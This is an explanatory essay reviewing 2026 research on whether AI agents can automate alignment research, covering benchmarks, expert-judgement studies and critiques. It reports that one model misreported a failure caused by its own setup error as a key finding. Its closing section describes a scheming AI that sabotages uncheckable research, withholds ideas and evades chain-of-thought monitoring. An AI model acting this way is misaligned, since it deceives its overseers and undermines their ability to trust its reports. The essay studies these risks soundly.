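He wants to automate alignment research because making superintelligent AI safe could take a huge amount of work, and human researchers are few and slow. They may also run out of time if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. His goal is an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, though people could still supervise it and check its results.

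Carlsmith is hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. AIs could do much of that work first, and some of it would make the rest easier to evaluate. For example, they could test whether AI assistance helps people find flaws in an argument, or how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or to improve AI itself face similar evaluation problems. But he warns that mistakes may matter less in other fields than in alignment research, and that solutions from those fields may arrive too late.

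He also says the plan could fail for lack of data. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. A model learning mathematics has centuries of finished proofs to read, even if they omit the search that led to them.

### Formal results

Machines can now prove difficult theorems, but this helps alignment only where alignment researchers need theorems. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, an exploratory post by a theorist at the mathematical research lab AIXI Labs, suggests that most of them need something else. According to the post, nobody in the field can really explain how even a machine that proved any theorem on request would lead to safe superintelligence.

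The post compares much of this mathematics to scrying, or staring into a glass to learn about something elsewhere. A theorist studies one problem closely, hoping to get ideas about another. For instance, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how a system could assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They wanted to be less confused about how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of, and did not plan to build an AI out of the resulting theorems.

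The theorist then imagines three machines. The first only determines whether a statement is provable. It would show which definitions lead to interesting theorems, but yes-or-no answers to all of the theorist's current conjectures probably wouldn't speed up the research much, because ideas for the next conjectures come from the proofs and the intuitions behind them. The second machine supplies the proofs. This would be substantially more useful, but the theorist and the lab's research fellows would get less practice thinking about the subject if they only read proofs instead of writing them. The third machine, which the post calls "a game changer", writes a high-quality textbook on any mathematical topic.

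Lean's check of 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis is closer to a yes-or-no answer, while Tao's explanation of the Jacobian counterexample is closer to a textbook. According to the post, models should become able to translate formal proofs into readable English. But writing a good textbook also requires deciding which ideas deserve a chapter, and neither Lean nor the existing proofs would settle that.

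This is one person's view of one research programme. A plain answer can be worth more to a theorist whose conjecture is closely tied to a practical method. For instance, the Alignment Research Center learned about the limits of its method directly from the counterexample to its conjecture about random sampling. The post also says mathematical models of real neural networks can be more direct and practical than scrying.

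### Experiments with a measurable target

Automated researchers have had their clearest success on alignment problems where progress can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner report on agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten known faults in small language models. These faults included sycophancy, which means going along with a user's stated belief even when it is false, and deception, which here meant knowingly saying something false under pressure.

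Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Agents could see what the others had tried and build on their code. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

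Each benchmark measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4, while an ordinary average would give 0.57. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by improving only the easy ones.

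For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced the faults in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they learned from repeated scores, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so it overstates their performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as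 a direct comparison.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more informative about whether agents need human guidance. They started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so expert advice about where to begin had no detectable benefit once the agents had a score to improve.

The agents still relied on what experts had written, because every project began with a survey of published methods. People had also used a good deal of judgement in choosing the faults and the benchmarks before the agents started. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because when agents had only one to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

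### Choosing and interpreting experiments

A score measures how well a method did, but a researcher also has to interpret the result and choose the next experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured these skills on eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one every time, carried them out so that strong programming couldn't hide weak judgement.

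Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for 40 hours. At least two human experts from a pool of 24 attempted each problem under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert on each problem. If the expert reaches a result after 20 hours of processor time and the model reaches it after 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. Efficiency among leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

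This is a strong result for a skill that papers seldom describe. But the problems came with fast, accurate feedback. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and the model saw a score for every solution it submitted. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made "messy" versions of four problems, where the model knew there was a hidden score but not how it worked. On these, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times.

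The argument about missing checks predicts a fall of that size, but with only four problems the fall was not statistically significant. The experts also never tried the messy versions, so they might have slowed down just as much. Without a score, the models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for testing, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly.

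The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small gain can be luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured this variation first and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

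Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found a more serious error of this kind when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the percentages added up would have accepted that report.

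Six models attempted 11 tasks in October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but no model reached the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have models grade one another's research.

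The difference between TasteVal and Epoch's tasks fits the idea that models do best with a clear score. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and models can do poorly even with a score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's technique, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could run experiments to see what worked, so a lack of feedback does not obviously explain the result.

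In TasteVal, too, no model's solution contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the lack of invention may be due to the problems and the 40-hour limit as much as to the models. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had been waiting for. The comparison fits these results, since an intern usually works on a problem someone else chose, under a supervisor who questions the findings.

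### Deciding what to measure

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make the most pessimistic case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that AI agents could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the agents intends to deceive anyone. The danger comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic mistakes. People would miss errors in this work, so a good score could be misleading, and training on human approval could not remove those errors.

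Bowkis and colleagues count choosing what to measure among the alignment research tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers can't test an advanced AI by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty in tests, and argue that it shows how the AI would behave when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues also include deciding which lines of research to fund and whether together they cover enough of the problem.

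A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* draws a comparison with aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers could check that an autopilot met its specification, but that check didn't show whether meeting the specification made the aircraft safe. Researchers who studied how people use machines had to supply new ideas, such as "mode confusion", in which a pilot misunderstands what the autopilot is doing.

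Chen and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by judging methods by their scores on published benchmarks rather than by a person's opinion. Someone still has to argue that a model that stops lying on those benchmarks will also be honest elsewhere. The results on the unseen benchmark and in the simulated conversations support that claim for similar situations, but they are much weaker evidence that a far more capable AI, which could recognise a test, would be honest.

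Some critics of Carlsmith's essay doubt that one can separate the easily checked part of science so neatly. One gave an example from neuroscience, where published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal differ by a factor of ten. The critic believes the shorter time is really how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would reproduce both numbers, so to resolve the conflict, somebody has to suspect that one experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is.

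Carlsmith's point about commercial pressure applies here, because biologists need AI that can raise such suspicions, and experiments can often test them. The critic's stronger objection is that people can usually check a model's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not its claim that nothing is missing, so they have no simple way of knowing how much the model fails to notice. They could partly test this by hiding known errors in research reports and counting how many the model finds, but this would measure only the kinds of error that people already know how to make.

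### Learning from experts' judgement

If no automatic check exists, developers could train models to predict experts' judgments, but this requires experts who agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude. When the researchers worked alone, their preferences between two proposals agreed only an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance.

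The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Agreement rose to 68% for the preferences they now felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Agreement on these pairs is about 77%.

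The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and most models did not clearly beat chance. More reasoning seemed to help, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and questioned whether they or the models had enough time to evaluate the proposals carefully.

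These results support the claim that expert judgement is a weak substitute for a checker, at least when experts judge quickly and alone. They also show that discussion can increase agreement between experts. Discussion may make their judgements more accurate, or the more persuasive person in each pair may have convinced the other of a wrong answer. We can't tell which from Baig and colleagues' data, because they measured agreement with experts and not whether the chosen projects succeeded.

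Other tests have the same limitation when they use human ratings as the answer key. One of the five tests that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems before release, used on Claude Opus 5.5 was a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Evaluators can do better when research has observable results. *DesignTaste* (2026) describes a study called *The Tasteful Agent*, which takes decisions from real engineering and research tasks and asks a model what to do next without telling it how things turned out. The evaluators know the outcome, so in principle they can compare the model's choice with what happened as well as with people's opinions. They have no such outcome for questions like whether an honesty test will still work on a superintelligent system.

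### Recording research as it happens

To collect decisions like these, someone has to record them before the result is known, because people later tend to remember their reasons as better than they were, or leave them out. Chen and colleagues required their agents to write a short paper explaining each method and its motivation before training began. The program then locked the text, so an agent could not change its rationale to suit the result. The agents also logged every score, so the project, unlike mathematics journals, recorded why the agents tried each idea and which ideas failed.

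Writing predictions down may also improve the research. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often began to predict the numerical results and list conditions for stopping early. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

Human researchers could keep similar records. The discussions in the TASTE study are a promising source, because experts had to explain preferences they had first expressed only as numbers. Recordings of such discussions would contain some of the knowledge that experts usually pass on in conversation. They would be most useful for the parts of alignment that have no score, because a model can't learn those through practice instead.

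Records of researchers' conversations would also be most dangerous in alignment research. Like a student of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, a model trained on them could learn the researchers' mistakes along with their insight, and there might never be a counterexample to correct it. The records should therefore include how confident people were, who disagreed and what later happened, even though this takes more effort than saving a transcript. Whether such records would help is also unproven. None of these studies compared a model trained on researchers' notes with a similar model trained on finished papers to see which made better decisions.

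### Turning vague questions into checkable ones

Another remedy is to restate a question so that a checker can answer it. The discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post about mathematicians who fear for their jobs, includes one attempt. A mathematician preparing a survey of AI safety used Claude and GPT to generate more than 100 pages of open problems, and has released them publicly for others to work on. As proofs become easier to produce, such a collection could attract many solutions.

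Other commenters doubt that the problems that matter most are ready for this. One example is reasoning about logical impossibilities. A theory of how an agent should choose may need to cover what would follow if a program gave a different output from the one it must give. No such situation exists, so nobody can work out the rules by looking at examples. According to one commenter, people need to make philosophical progress before they can list the properties a solution should have. Lean could check a theorem based on a hasty definition, but the theorem might have nothing to do with AI.

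*Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* warns of a similar failure that can happen even without a bad definition. Researchers can become so interested in a mathematical problem that they forget why they took it up. According to the post, this has stalled much of academic learning theory, where models that were once useful for finding ideas have become fields with prestigious open problems. AI could make this worse by producing a steady supply of correct theorems, each suggesting another.

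Restating a question works better when people can test the restatement. The Alignment Research Center can compare its estimates with the measured behaviour of small networks, so it has some protection against proving irrelevant theorems. Carlsmith's plan to begin with experimental work has the same advantage, because AI researchers could first show that an evaluation method catches mistakes when people know the answer.

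That plan becomes much harder if the AI is scheming, meaning it is secretly working against its developers to gain power. Such an AI could do honest work where people can check it and sabotage the research they can't check, so its good record would be misleading. It could also hold back its best ideas. Reading its chain of thought might expose some of this, but recent models have become harder to monitor. Carlsmith thinks developers might still get useful research from a scheming AI, but he calls the prospect "quite scary" and expects it to require especially strong ways of evaluating the research itself, which people currently lack for conceptual alignment research.
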